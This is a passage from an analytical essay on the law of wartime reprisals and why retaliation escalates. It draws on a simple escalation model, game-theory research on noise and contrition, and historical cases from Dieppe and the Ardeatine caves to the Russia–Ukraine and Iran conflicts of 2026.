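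An absolute ban makes sense on these figures if governments at war usually overrate their chances and cannot tell the promising cases from the rest. That is plausible, since they act in anger and on poor information, and judge the enemy's guilt themselves. The United Nations War Crimes Commission wrote in 1948 that reprisals had too often been a "convenient cloak" for disregarding the law. But this reasoning justifies the ban only as long as governments judge badly. If an impartial panel could pick out the cases with an even chance of success, the argument from failure would support allowing those reprisals.

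It also provides little information about threats, which the American argument for deterrence mostly relies on. A threat can protect civilians without anyone carrying it out, and Moir notes that Article 51(6) does not technically prohibit threats of reprisal. Moir suspects that Britain and the United States want to keep the threat but would never act on it. An enemy that suspected the same would have little reason to be deterred, and one that did not might still defy the threat. The government that made it would then have to choose between killing civilians and losing credibility.

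Neither argument fully explains the existing law. If the danger of escalation were the whole reason, states should also have banned reprisals against soldiers, which can start a cycle of violations just as easily. Innocence would also be a reason to protect conscripts who never wore the wrong uniform, yet A may still use expanding bullets against them in reprisal. The best explanation is probably that A may lawfully try to kill those conscripts anyway, so the reprisal changes only how it may kill them, whereas a reprisal against the baker's sister would make her a target.

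## How limited retaliation escalates

A response that spares civilians can still start a cycle of retaliation. State B may retaliate for State A's airport closure, and A may retaliate in turn. Each government may believe it is only returning what it received. Simple arithmetic shows how fast such an exchange can grow and which limits would stop it.

### A model of repeated responses

Suppose B's seizure of the fishing boats does A $10 million of harm. Each side overrates the harm it suffers by a factor of *m*, so if *m* is 1.4, A perceives its loss as $14 million. Each side then returns a share *r* of the harm it perceives. A's response does $10 million × *r* × *m* of harm, B's answer does *r* × *m* times as much as A's response, and so on. If *r* × *m* is greater than 1, the harm grows with every exchange. If it is less than 1, the harm from each response shrinks toward zero, and the total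 for both sides, including the first wrong, comes to $10 million divided by (1 − *r* × *m*).

| How the two sides respond | First response | Eighth response | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return everything, perceive accurately (*r* = 1, *m* = 1) | $10 million | $10 million | No limit |
| Return everything, overrate by 40% (*r* = 1, *m* = 1.4) | $14 million | $148 million | No limit |
| Return 60%, overrate by 40% (*r* = 0.6, *m* = 1.4) | $8.4 million | $2.5 million | $62.5 million |
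| The same, but B may not answer A's first response | $8.4 million | None | $18.4 million |

In the second row neither government means to escalate, yet the eighth response does almost 15 times as much harm as the seizure. In the third row both hold back 40 per cent, so each response is 0.84 times the size of the last, and the total harm is 6.25 times the first wrong. If both overrate their losses by 40 per cent, each must return less than about 71 per cent of the loss it perceives for the responses to shrink.

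Adding the bar on counter-reprisals, as in the last row, cuts the total to 1.84 times the first wrong. The bar lowers the total more than restraint does. Even if A inflicted the full $14 million it thought it had lost, the total would be $24 million if B did not retaliate.

The bar has this effect only if A and B agree on who began. If they disagree, as in the quarrel over the old chart, each considers its own reply the permitted one. The total then returns to $62.5 million, or grows without limit if both retaliate in full.

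Even if A and B agree on who began, they can still disagree about whether the response was proportionate. In the last row, A returns $8.4 million, which B experiences as nearly $11.8 million. If B has correctly estimated A's loss at $10 million, it will conclude that A's response was excessive and may retaliate for the excess. For B to see the response as no larger than the original wrong, A can return at most 1/*m*² of what it thinks it lost, or about half.

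### Two fingers and a lever

The 40 per cent in this example is close to a figure that neuroscientists measured in 2003. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's left index finger through a small lever, for three seconds at a time. A motor began each trial by pressing one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. The researchers told each person to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told. Force rose in every pair, by 38 per cent a turn on average, and after eight turns it had increased by 3.2 newtons.

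To find out why, the researchers tested another 12 people individually. A motor pressed on a finger of each person's left hand, and the person then tried to reproduce the force by pushing on that finger with the right hand. They consistently pushed too hard, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor instead. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and subtracts part of the sensation, so people feel their own push as about half as strong as an equal push from outside. On this account, when two children in a shoving match each say the other pushed harder, both are accurately reporting what they felt.

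Both *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* and *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* describe the single-person result, and its disappearance when people use a joystick or slider, as consistent findings.

The finding that force escalates between two people has held up less well. In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016) pointed out that the pairs in the 2003 study had started from a very light touch, and that nobody had tested heavier ones. They also objected that people tested alone had felt their own push in two fingers, whereas someone pressing on a partner feels it only in the pressing finger. When eight people used a single finger to both feel and press, they pushed too hard below 2 newtons and too softly above it.

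Sixteen pairs then exchanged forces across a curtain, starting from between 2 and 10 newtons. Their exchanges converged, and one sample pair settled between 2 and 3 newtons. Another 15 pairs sat face to face, and 22 of those 30 people pushed back much more weakly than they had been pushed, so the force faded rapidly. In each pair, either both partners held back or neither did. Takagi and colleagues could not say whether the cause was the other person's gaze, the closeness of a stranger or the sight of the other's reaction.

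In the model, *m* is greater than 1 for small blows and less than 1 for large ones, so an exchange climbs or falls to a steady level. This is less alarming than endless growth, but a light provocation still gets a heavier response.

Results are similar for people who have a reason to be annoyed with each other. In *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict* (McCurry, May and Donaldson, 2024), 52 couples played a reaction game over 30 rounds. The winner of each round chose the volume of an unpleasant noise for the loser's headphones, on a scale of one to eight. Partners matched each other closely, but the volume did not rise over time, even though the average choice of 3.7 left plenty of room for it to rise. Players also showed far more amusement than anger, so the results may not apply to serious quarrels. In *Men’s impulsivity underpins gender differences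 in aggressive behaviour*, a 2025 experiment with paired opponents, aggression moved in cycles. When one player kept raising the volume, the other first backed off and then matched it, after which the first gave way. The swings were small, about 0.16 of a step on either side of an average near 3.4.

None of this measures *m* for governments. A minister who closes an airport has no fingertip sensation to subtract, and the joystick result suggests that acting through a machine removes the bodily error. Governments can still be expected to overrate their injuries, partly because they know their own losses in more detail than the other side's. Boyd and Mathew's (2021) review of the psychology literature cites extensive evidence that people judge blame and fairness in their own favour, and that this bias prevents opponents in lawsuits from settling before trial. People also retaliate against selfishness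 more than they reward generosity, even when the slight is illusory, according to University of Chicago research described in Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate*. A value of *m* somewhat above 1 is therefore a reasonable assumption for disputes between states, but 1.4 is only an illustration.

### How one error echoes

The first row of the table shows that exchanges can go on forever even when both sides perceive harm accurately. Game theorists study this case with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used for his computer tournaments around 1980, the players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and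 then copies the other player's previous move.

Suppose A and B both follow tit for tat, and each season either may seize the other's boats or leave them alone. In the second season, one of B's captains seizes a boat by mistake. In the third, A copies the seizure while B copies A's earlier restraint. In the fourth, they swap roles, and the seizures keep alternating. Each side then averages 2.5 points a season instead of the 3 it would earn if both held back. In *Don't Look Back in Anger*, Herrera and Kydd (2024) describe how a second mistake can make this worse. If the side whose turn it is to hold back seizes a boat by accident, both sides seize boats that season, and each then copies the other's seizures forever, earning 1 point a season.

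Even rare mistakes can reduce cooperation. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original code of the 63 submitted programs and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs. When they gave every move a 1 per cent chance of flipping to its opposite, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat lost its lead. One program that overtook it, by Otto Borufsen, behaves much like tit for tat but has routines for escaping both mutual defection and alternating retaliation.

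*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three remedies for errors. One is generosity, which means letting some defections go unpunished. If each side forgives one defection in ten at random, a mistaken defection sets off nine retaliations on average before one side forgives. If each forgives one in three, it sets off two. Wu and Axelrod found generosity highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors.

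Too much generosity invites exploitation. With Axelrod's points, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against a generous tit for tat gets 5 points for each defection. When it then cooperates, it gets 3 points if the other side forgives the defection and nothing if it does not. Once the generous player forgives more than a third of defections, this averages more than the 3 points a round that steady cooperation earns. Under noise, the program that won the reproduced tournament cooperated 61 per cent of the time, slightly less than the average, while tit for tat cooperated 70 per cent of the time. Knight and colleagues add that the comparison is hardly fair to the original authors, who had not designed their programs for errors. But it suggests that generosity is less successful when some of the other programs are ready to exploit it.

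The second remedy is contrition. A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn, and both then return to cooperation. B would lose one boat for the one its captain took, and the retaliation would stop. Wu and Axelrod found that contrition worked even better than generosity when the other players had adapted to errors, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. The third remedy is a strategy called Pavlov, which switches its choice whenever the last result was poor. It was not robust.

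The contrite player voluntarily follows the bar on counter-reprisals, and the two share a weakness. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, found that the contrite player copes much better than tit for tat with mistakes in carrying out a move, but that mistakes in perception defeat it. A player won't accept retaliation as deserved if it doesn't think it did what it is being punished for.

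### Getting out without agreeing who began

In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring 20. The United States blamed an outdated map. If China had accepted that explanation, the bombing would have counted as an error of execution, for which an apology and payment are a natural remedy. Herrera and Kydd distinguish such errors from divergent perceptions, where each side believes that it cooperated and the other defected. Two contrite players in that position each wait for the other to accept punishment, and both keep defecting.

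Herrera and Kydd tested strategies that return to cooperation without atonement. The simplest retaliates only after two defections in a row. Another, Cooperate After Mutual Punishment, retaliates when exploited but cooperates again after one round in which both sides have punished each other. A third, Don't Look Back in Anger, also resumes cooperation after two rounds of mutual punishment, or when its own loss came directly after a gain at the other's expense. In computer tournaments with conflicting beliefs about the past, these three did well together and often beat strategies that insisted on redress. Herrera and Kydd's historical example is the aftermath of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, when the United States and China punished each other for a limited time and then resumed cooperation without agreeing on who had acted wrongly.

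This result counts against the part of the law of countermeasures that lets A keep its airports closed until B has paid for the spoiled catch. If B sincerely believes that it owes nothing, A's insistence on payment can prolong the dispute indefinitely. The wartime rule, under which reprisals stop when the enemy's breach stops, is closer to the strategies that succeeded. But under that rule the victim may go uncompensated, and a wrongdoer who knows this has less to fear.

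In Boyd and Mathew's model, players can still seek some redress. A player who thinks the other has defected asks an arbitrator, who is right only some of the time. If the arbitrator confirms the defection, the accused falls into "bad standing" and must cooperate through one round of retaliation. If not, the accuser falls into bad standing. Either way, both players then return to good standing, so even a wrong ruling subjects the innocent player to only one round of retaliation.

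The arbitrator has to be more accurate than a coin toss, but not especially accurate. If cooperation gives the other player three times what the cooperator gives up, and errors are rare, an accuracy of about 75 per cent keeps players from ignoring the arbitrator. When errors are common, about 80 per cent keeps them from defecting. Even if half of all intended acts of cooperation went wrong, 90 per cent would be enough. Players have to act on the ruling even if they disagree with it, which is a large assumption for states, because a government that is sure of its innocence must accept a punishment it thinks unjust.

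### How much trust a reprisal needs

Even a well-measured response can fail because the other side misreads its purpose. Eliav Lieblich made this argument in *Reprisals and the Paradox of Trust* (Just Security, April 2026), written during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. He used "reprisal" for any retaliation meant to change an enemy's behaviour, whether or not it met the legal definition. He argued that a reprisal works only if the enemy believes that it did a particular act, that the retaliation is a response to that act, and that the retaliation will end if the act ends. If the aim is for the public to pressure its leaders, the public must also believe all three and be able to change the leaders' decisions. Each side in that war thought it was replying to the other, so even the first belief was missing. Lieblich's paradox is that enemies who trusted each other enough for reprisals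 to work would probably not be fighting such a war.

The first belief depends more on a shared record than on trust. B's ministers may distrust A's and still accept a satellite photograph showing where the boats were. But the photograph can't settle what the treaty allowed. Herrera and Kydd observe that historians of the First World War broadly agree on the sequence of events but still argue over whether Russia's mobilisation or Germany's invasion of Belgium started the war. So the record must also include a ruling on the disputed rule from someone whose decision both sides will act on.

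The second belief also depends mainly on evidence. A can state in advance which act will bring which response, and then respond only when that act occurs. B can then see from the dates that A's responses follow B's acts, even if B has a low opinion of A. This fails when A's attacks don't depend on what B does. A government bent on destroying its enemy's regime will attack whatever the enemy does, so the enemy is right to disbelieve it if it claims otherwise.

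Trust matters most for the third belief, because it concerns what A will do later. If A has stopped on time before, that is some evidence that it will do so again, but it may behave differently when more is at stake. The two sides need less trust if they divide the exchange into steps. B might release two boats and wait for A to readmit two flights a week, so that B would lose two boats rather than ten if A broke its promise. Russia and Ukraine regularly exchange prisoners with little goodwill. Choosing a measure that A can undo also helps.

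The public's belief depends on whether people can get reliable news and influence their government, and trust between the enemies would provide neither. A retaliating state can avoid this problem by addressing its message to the officials who made the decision, as a formal demand does.

Lieblich's argument is convincing for wars in which one side wants to eliminate the other, but much less so for a dispute over ten boats, where both governments expect to go on dealing with each other.

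### Which rule dampens which cause

Most of the legal conditions act on a particular cause of escalation.

| Legal rule | Cause of escalation | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| A proven earlier wrong by the target state | Responses to an accident or to the wrong party | Keeps an exchange from starting |
| Prior demand | Errors the wrongdoer does not know about | Gives it a chance to admit and repair the error before anyone retaliates |
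| Warning and a decision at the highest level | Anger and haste | Puts time between injury and response |
| Proportionality | Returning too much | Lowers *r* |
| Bar on counter-reprisals | Answers to answers | Ends the exchange after one response |
| Protected people | New victims with grievances of their own | Limits who has a reason to retaliate |
| Reversible measures that end when the wrong ends | Doubt that compliance will bring relief | Makes the third of Lieblich's beliefs easier to hold |
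| Dispute procedures that stay in force | Disagreement about who began | Supplies a ruling both sides can act on |

Some experimental evidence supports waiting before responding to an injury. McCurry and colleagues made some winners wait five, ten or 15 seconds before choosing a volume. Among winners whose faces showed anger or disgust, the average choice was 5.6 without a wait and 3.7 with one. Players who waited longer than required chose even lower volumes. The three delays worked about equally well, but made no difference to calm players. A cabinet that deliberates for a week has more time to cool down, but it may also become more convinced that it is right.

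Proportionality limits retaliation less than it appears to. If A may do as much harm as it suffered, and A itself estimates that harm, the law permits the pattern in the second row of the first table, where each response is 40 per cent larger than the last. An outside assessor who measured the loss accurately would stop the responses from growing, but the exchange would continue as long as each side answered the other.

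A can follow most of these rules even if B follows none, but the ban on counter-reprisals works only if B obeys it. Suppose both sides overestimate their losses by 40 per cent, and B retaliates for the full loss it thinks it suffered. If A returns half of what it thinks it lost, each round is only slightly smaller than the last, and the total harm reaches 85 times the first wrong. If A returns 30 per cent, the total is about 3.4 times the first wrong. But A's first response would then cost B only $4.2 million, which would not deter a government that expected to gain more than that from seizing the boats.

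## Whether states at war kept the rules

Warring governments have seldom met all the conditions for a lawful reprisal, and many have not tried to. They have retaliated mainly against prisoners and civilians, often without warning, and the enemy has usually hit back instead of complying. The most encouraging case is poison gas, which the main European armies held ready throughout the Second World War and almost never used against each other on the battlefield.

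### Shackled prisoners after Dieppe

On 19 August 1942 a mostly Canadian force raided the French port of Dieppe and lost more than half its men. The Germans captured an order to tie prisoners' hands so that they could not destroy their papers. Germany announced that it would bind its Dieppe prisoners in return. The British government said it would cancel any such order, and Germany dropped the plan. Up to this point the exchange went much as it should under the law, with a complaint, a threat and a correction.

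On the night of 3 October 1942, British commandos landed on Sark, one of the German-occupied Channel Islands, tied up several captured soldiers and killed some who tried to get away. Germany then bound the hands of nearly 1,400 prisoners taken at Dieppe. Britain gave Germany until 10 October to stop. When it didn't, Britain and Canada, which held many of the German prisoners, handcuffed an equal number. Germany then tripled the number of prisoners it had bound, to more than 4,000. At a camp in Bowmanville, Ontario, German prisoners barricaded themselves in and fought their guards rather than accept the handcuffs.

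Britain and Canada did not match Germany's tripling of the number of shackled prisoners. They removed the handcuffs on 12 December, after an appeal from Switzerland, which looked after prisoners' interests on both sides. Germany kept shackling prisoners, with less and less conviction, until November 1943.

The 1929 ban on reprisals against prisoners bound both Britain and Germany, but they disagreed about whether the first act in the dispute was a violation. Britain held that the convention let soldiers tie a prisoner's hands while the fighting went on around him, and Germany held that it did not. Britain answered with equal numbers and Germany with three times as many, so the tying of a handful of men on Sark led to the shackling of more than 5,000 within weeks. The exchange stopped growing only because Britain accepted an unequal result. Its own men stayed shackled for another 11 months,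 but Germany had no new British measure to answer.

### A fixed ratio in Rome

On 23 March 1944 Italian partisans set off a bomb in Via Rasella, in Rome, as a company of German police marched past, killing 33 of them. Hitler's headquarters ordered ten Italians killed for each German. The next day SS men under Herbert Kappler, who ran the German security police in the city, shot 335 men and boys in the Ardeatine caves. The SS had taken most of the victims from prisons. German courts had sentenced only a handful to death, and some 75 were Jews whom the Germans had been holding for deportation.

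The German order to kill ten people for each policeman killed met none of the conditions for a reprisal, although a ratio fixed in advance can look like a limit. The Germans did not ask the partisans to give themselves up. They announced the order in the newspapers only after carrying it out, when a threat could no longer change anyone's conduct. The victims had no part in the bombing, and nobody could derive the number ten from the harm done. Kappler did not keep to the ratio either. The first count of the dead was 32, which gave 320 victims. When another policeman died, he added ten names on his own authority, and his men then brought five people too many and shot them as well.

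The ratio nevertheless influenced the trials. British military courts convicted three German generals over the massacre and sentenced them to death, Mackensen and Mälzer in 1946 and Kesselring in 1947. The British authorities commuted the sentences to imprisonment. At Kesselring's trial the judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that the rules did not clearly prohibit all executions of innocent people in reprisal. The courts gave no reasons, so their verdicts do not show whether they considered all such executions unlawful or only those in this massacre.

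The Italian military tribunal that tried Kappler in 1948 did give reasons. It found that the massacre was not a lawful reprisal because it was disproportionate. It compared ranks as well as numbers, since the dead in the caves included generals and the dead in Via Rasella were ordinary policemen. But it convicted him of murder only for the 15 people killed beyond the 320 covered by the ratio in Hitler's order, because it could not rule out that he had believed the order was lawful.

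Other German units claimed far higher ratios. One of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile killing squads, shot 2,100 Jews in alleged reprisal for the killing of 21 German soldiers, a case later tried at Nuremberg. The Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023) cites this as an example of clear disproportion. The claim of reprisal was also a pretext, since the squads were killing Jews wherever they found them.

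### Eighty prisoners in Haute-Savoie

In the summer of 1944 German forces in France were executing captured members of the resistance, whom they regarded as criminals. The Allied command had declared in July that the resistance army was part of the Allied forces and that its men had the rights of soldiers. In August the resistance in Haute-Savoie, in the French Alps, learned that the Germans had shot 80 of its people and announced that it would shoot 80 German prisoners in return.

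The ICRC obtained a postponement of several days and asked the German authorities to treat captured resisters as prisoners of war. If they agreed, the resistance would spare the 80. The German authorities did not answer, and the resistance shot the 80.

Unlike Kappler, the resistance could point to a prior wrong, made a demand that the Germans could easily have met, let a neutral body deliver it, waited, and killed no more people than the enemy had. It still broke the 1929 ban, because the people it shot were prisoners with no known part in the executions.

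Some writers credit the shootings with ending the German executions, which would make this a rare successful reprisal. The evidence is weak, because German forces were by then in full retreat from France and had fewer chances to capture anyone. The episode better illustrates a problem with the demand, which the resistance addressed to authorities who were losing control of the region and may not have been able to answer within days.

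### Truces and relapses between Iran and Iraq

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and over the next eight years the two countries bombed and shelled each other's cities. According to the Lieber Institute, both claimed a right of reprisal in letters to the United Nations between 1983 and 1987, although the Yugoslavia tribunal named only Iraq as having done so. Almost no other government has openly claimed this right since 1949.

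In June 1984 the UN Secretary-General persuaded Iran and Iraq to stop attacking purely civilian areas, and the UN sent small inspection teams to Baghdad and Tehran. The truce held for about nine months, until March 1985, and new rounds of attacks and shorter pauses followed. In the last round, which was among the worst, Iraq fired nearly 200 missiles at Iranian cities between late February and April 1988, and Iran fired fewer than half as many back. More than a million people fled Tehran. The war ended in a ceasefire that August.

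The 1984 truce between Iran and Iraq met most of the legal requirements for ending retaliation. Both governments stopped at the same time, neither had to admit that it had begun the exchange, and outsiders could check reports of violations. But the truce covered only attacks on cities, and the war continued, which left both governments with a motive to hurt each other. By 1988 Iraq had also modified its missiles to reach Tehran, so exchanges were no longer equal and Iraq had less reason to hold back than in 1984.

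### Gas in the Second World War

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war. Britain, France and others joined on the condition that it would no longer bind them towards an enemy who used gas first. This left them free under the Protocol to retaliate with gas, and wartime leaders threatened to do so. Churchill warned Germany in May 1942 that Britain would treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on itself. Roosevelt, whose country had not ratified the Protocol, promised in 1943 that the United States would use gas only if its enemies did so first.

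In the Second World War, Germany had large stocks of poison gas, including nerve agents that the Allies lacked. Hitler's advisers appear to have believed, wrongly, that the Allies had nerve agents too. Neither side used gas systematically on European battlefields, even when Germany faced defeat.

Historians have proposed other reasons for this restraint. Gas slows an advancing army and gives little advantage against troops with masks. The German army depended on horses, which were hard to protect. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), attributed the restraint to the armies' own habits, since their commanders disliked gas and had not prepared to use it on a large scale. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), gave more weight to a moral norm that set gas apart from other weapons.

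Fear of retaliation explains better than these accounts do why states used gas mainly against people who could not reply in kind. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, defending it as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities, and Japan used gas in China. Neither victim could respond with gas. Germany murdered millions of people who could not retaliate, many of them with gas, but did not use gas in battle against armies that could. The taboo alone does not easily explain Britain's conduct. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with it. They advised against this, partly because they doubted that gas would be decisive and partly because Germany would retaliate.

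The British discussion suggests that the explanations work together. Fear might not have held Britain back if gas had promised a quick victory, and dislike might not have if Germany had had no gas. Gas also suited deterrence better than most weapons because the rule was simple, nobody could use gas on a large scale unnoticed, and a few people at the top made the decision. Bombing lacked these features. German aircraft that had probably lost their way bombed central London on the night of 24 August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and Hitler soon ordered mass attacks on London in the name of retaliation.

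### Measuring reciprocity across a century

Single cases can support almost any view of retaliation. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, therefore compared states' conduct across the twentieth century in an article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), and a book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014). His data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies he scored each side's treatment of the other separately in nine areas:

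- the treatment of prisoners
- the treatment of the wounded
- the treatment of civilians
- aerial bombing
- chemical and biological weapons
- conduct at sea
- cultural property
- armistices
- declarations of war

Each score falls on a four-step scale from full compliance to none. It reflects how large, frequent and clear the violations were, and whether leaders ordered them or soldiers committed them on their own. Morrow then tested statistically which factors predict a side's score, including the enemy's conduct, the treaties each side had ratified and whether the side being scored was a democracy.

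One side's compliance rose and fell with the other's, more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified also behaved better whatever the enemy did, but ratification made little difference to other governments. The effect of joint ratification fits the argument about disputes over who broke the rules first. Two governments that have accepted the same text agree more often on what counts as a breach, so they are less likely to mistake a permitted act for a first breach.

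States complied least with the rules on the treatment of civilians, and the ban on chemical and biological weapons was among the best kept. Morrow attributes the difference to how much control governments have over violations. A government decides whether to release gas, but thousands of soldiers have the chance to rob or kill a civilian. An enemy who sees such a killing cannot tell whether the government wanted it, and threatening to retaliate puts pressure on a government that may be unable to prevent the next one.

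The correlation between the two sides' conduct does not prove that retaliation enforces the law. In a war for survival, both may abandon restraint at about the same time without either responding to the other. Even if one side is responding, the correlation could reflect a feud as easily as an enforced rule, because matched cruelty counts as reciprocity just as matched restraint does. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), found no evidence that states which had joined the treaties protecting civilians were less likely to kill them deliberately. They studied the treatment of civilians, where Morrow found compliance worst, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

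### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine had retaliated against each other for years, almost never claiming a legal right of reprisal, before they spoke of "symmetrical responses" in 2025. After Russia began attacking Ukraine's power grid in 2022, President Putin asked "But who started it?", pointed to the bombing of the Crimean bridge and of power lines from the Kursk nuclear station, and said that Russia could not leave such acts without a response. He did not ask Ukraine to obey any rule of war. According to the Lieber Institute's analysis, Russia's conduct was revenge, on a scale that no violation by Ukraine would have justified.

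In December 2023, one retaliatory attack quickly led to another. On 29 December Russia launched 158 missiles and drones, killing more than 40 Ukrainian civilians. The next day Ukraine attacked Belgorod, in Russia, where Russian officials reported more than 20 dead. Russia attacked Kharkiv the same day, injuring at least 28 civilians. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, examines the law on these attacks in the Lieber Institute's *Retaliatory Warfare and International Humanitarian Law* (2024). Both countries have joined Additional Protocol I, which bans reprisals against civilians, and neither made a reservation like Britain's. If Ukraine aimed at Belgorod itself or its civilians, it broke the law, but Russia still could not have justified the attack on Kharkiv as a reprisal.

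Schmitt also explained why states rarely need the law of reprisals. An attack on a military target is lawful whatever its motive, provided it meets the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions. A government that wants to retaliate is therefore better off describing its target as military, because it then does not have to give a warning, make the decision at the highest level, or stop when the enemy does.

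The strikes on Russian warehouses in 2026 followed this pattern. Russia had spent years attacking Nova Poshta, Ukraine's main private delivery company. By the company's count, Russian attacks had hit over 400 of its terminals and branches before 2026 began, destroying some and damaging others. On 15 June three ballistic missiles hit its largest sorting centre, in Kyiv. On 18 July Ukrainian drones hit two warehouse complexes of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, one near Moscow and one in the Tambov region. According to Meduza's *A legitimate target or a war crime?*, the drone strikes killed eight people, injured dozens and, by preliminary estimates, cost sellers more than 150 billion roubles. On 19 July Russia destroyed another Nova Poshta terminal, in Kharkiv.

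Officials gave two accounts of the strikes. A senior Ukrainian official told the *Financial Times* that they were retaliation for Nova Poshta. President Zelensky, speaking later beside the German chancellor, said that Russia had struck Ukrainian warehouses and "we gave them a worthy response against Wildberries" (London Business News, *Ukraine vows to strike back at Russia's critical infrastructure*). But immediately after the strikes he had said that the warehouses supplied sanctioned components for drones and navigation equipment, which would make them military targets. The two accounts are compatible in law, since a lawful attack can also be an act of retaliation. But only the claim about drone parts can justify the strikes, because the Protocol does not accept retaliation as a justification.

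Lawyers and commentators disagree mainly about the facts behind that claim.

- The Just Security primer *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* says that a warehouse which regularly channels components to the military is a lawful target, even if most of its goods are civilian. A warehouse whose ordinary stock might one day end up in a drone is not. The attacker must judge each building separately.
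- A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Meduza thought the warehouses unlikely to qualify, because selling goods with a possible military use is not enough.
- Ruslan Leviev, who co-founded the Conflict Intelligence Team, an investigative group, called both sides' attacks on logistics centres war crimes. Kirill Martynov, editor of *Novaya Gazeta Europe*, called the Wildberries centres legitimate targets.
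- Hans Petter Midttun, a former Norwegian defence attaché in Kyiv, argued in Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way* that the two governments offer identical justifications and that only Ukraine's fits the facts.

Midttun is right that similar targets need not have the same legal status, but his conclusion is weaker because it rests partly on Russia being the aggressor. Under the principle of equal application, the rules on attacks bind the victim of an invasion as much as the invader. On 25 June Zelensky announced a 40-day operation to "influence the aggressor state" and press for an end to the war. According to Just Security's primer, pressure to stop fighting is not a military advantage, so that aim alone cannot make a warehouse a lawful target. By late July Ukraine had struck at least 12 Wildberries warehouses. To justify the strikes it would need evidence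 about each warehouse, and it has not published enough to settle whether they were lawful.

Russia did not treat the strikes as breaches of the laws of war either, and its Investigative Committee opened a terrorism case. The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over strikes on Russian territory because Russia never joined it. In 2024 the court did issue warrants for four senior Russians over attacks on targets that included Ukraine's power system.

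Ukraine came closer to the legal model of retaliation when it paired its threats with offers of a truce and made clear what would trigger its strikes, what kind of target it would hit and what would end them. Zelensky proposed a truce covering both countries' energy systems and said that Russia would otherwise "receive the same in return" for blackouts, according to UNN's *Zelenskyy called for an energy truce*. In a speech on 12 October, he repeated that Ukraine would retaliate over the winter if Russia refused a mutual halt, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zelenskyy warns Kyiv will retaliate this winter if Russia rejects truce* (2026). A few days earlier, he had promised in an interview to answer strikes on Ukraine's energy system by striking oil refineries but not civilian objects, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Moscow unveils 'new doctrine' targeting Ukrainian civilians*.

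None of this had visibly changed Russia's conduct by late autumn. On 25 November Zelensky was still describing Russian attacks on power lines and substations and promising to answer every strike (UA.News, *Zelenskyy announced that a Russian military airfield had been struck*). There is also no good evidence that Russians are pressing their leaders to stop. Midttun cites a poll by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, in which a record 67 per cent of Russians favoured peace talks. But the poll dates from February, months before the July campaign, and 57 per cent of the same respondents called the attacks on Ukraine's grid justified.

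### Power and water in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began a large bombing campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran answered with missiles and drones across the region. A strike soon hit a desalination plant on the Iranian island of Qeshm, reportedly cutting off water to about 30 villages, and Iran's foreign minister warned that it set a dangerous precedent. Shortly afterwards an Iranian drone damaged a desalination plant in Bahrain. About 100 million people in the region depend on such plants, according to Tadesse Kebebew's *Water Under Fire*. Kebebew found that the governments gave political or strategic reasons for retaliating in their statements and did not claim a legal right of reprisal.

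None of the three main parties has joined Additional Protocol I, which leaves more room for a genuine reprisal claim than there was in Ukraine. In March President Trump threatened Iran's power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas normally passes. Some lawyers then made the reprisal argument that the government had not made. The table compares the argument in *Two distinct reasons striking Iran's power plants is lawful*, from Lawfire, a blog hosted by Duke University, with the objections in two Just Security analyses, the July primer and *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations*.

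| Condition | Lawfire's case for reprisal | Just Security's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier violation | Iran had attacked neutral ships and civilian sites in the Gulf | Accepts that Iran broke the law many times |
| Victim takes the reprisal | The violations endangered the United States and other countries | The United States was not the victim of the attacks on shipping |
| Purpose | No other reasonable way to make Iran comply with the laws of war | Officials wanted to force Iran to accept a deal, and spoke of retribution |
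| Warning and last resort | Trump gave an explicit warning, and diplomacy showed little sign of success | The exchanges between Iran and its enemies did not meet these conditions |
| Proportionality | The closure of the strait threatened food and energy supplies worldwide | Bombing a country back to the "Stone Age" is not proportionate to its violations |

Lawfire also argues that the plants could be lawful targets without any reprisal, because Iran's forces draw on the same grid as civilians. Just Security accepts that this could be true of particular plants, but not of every plant in the country.

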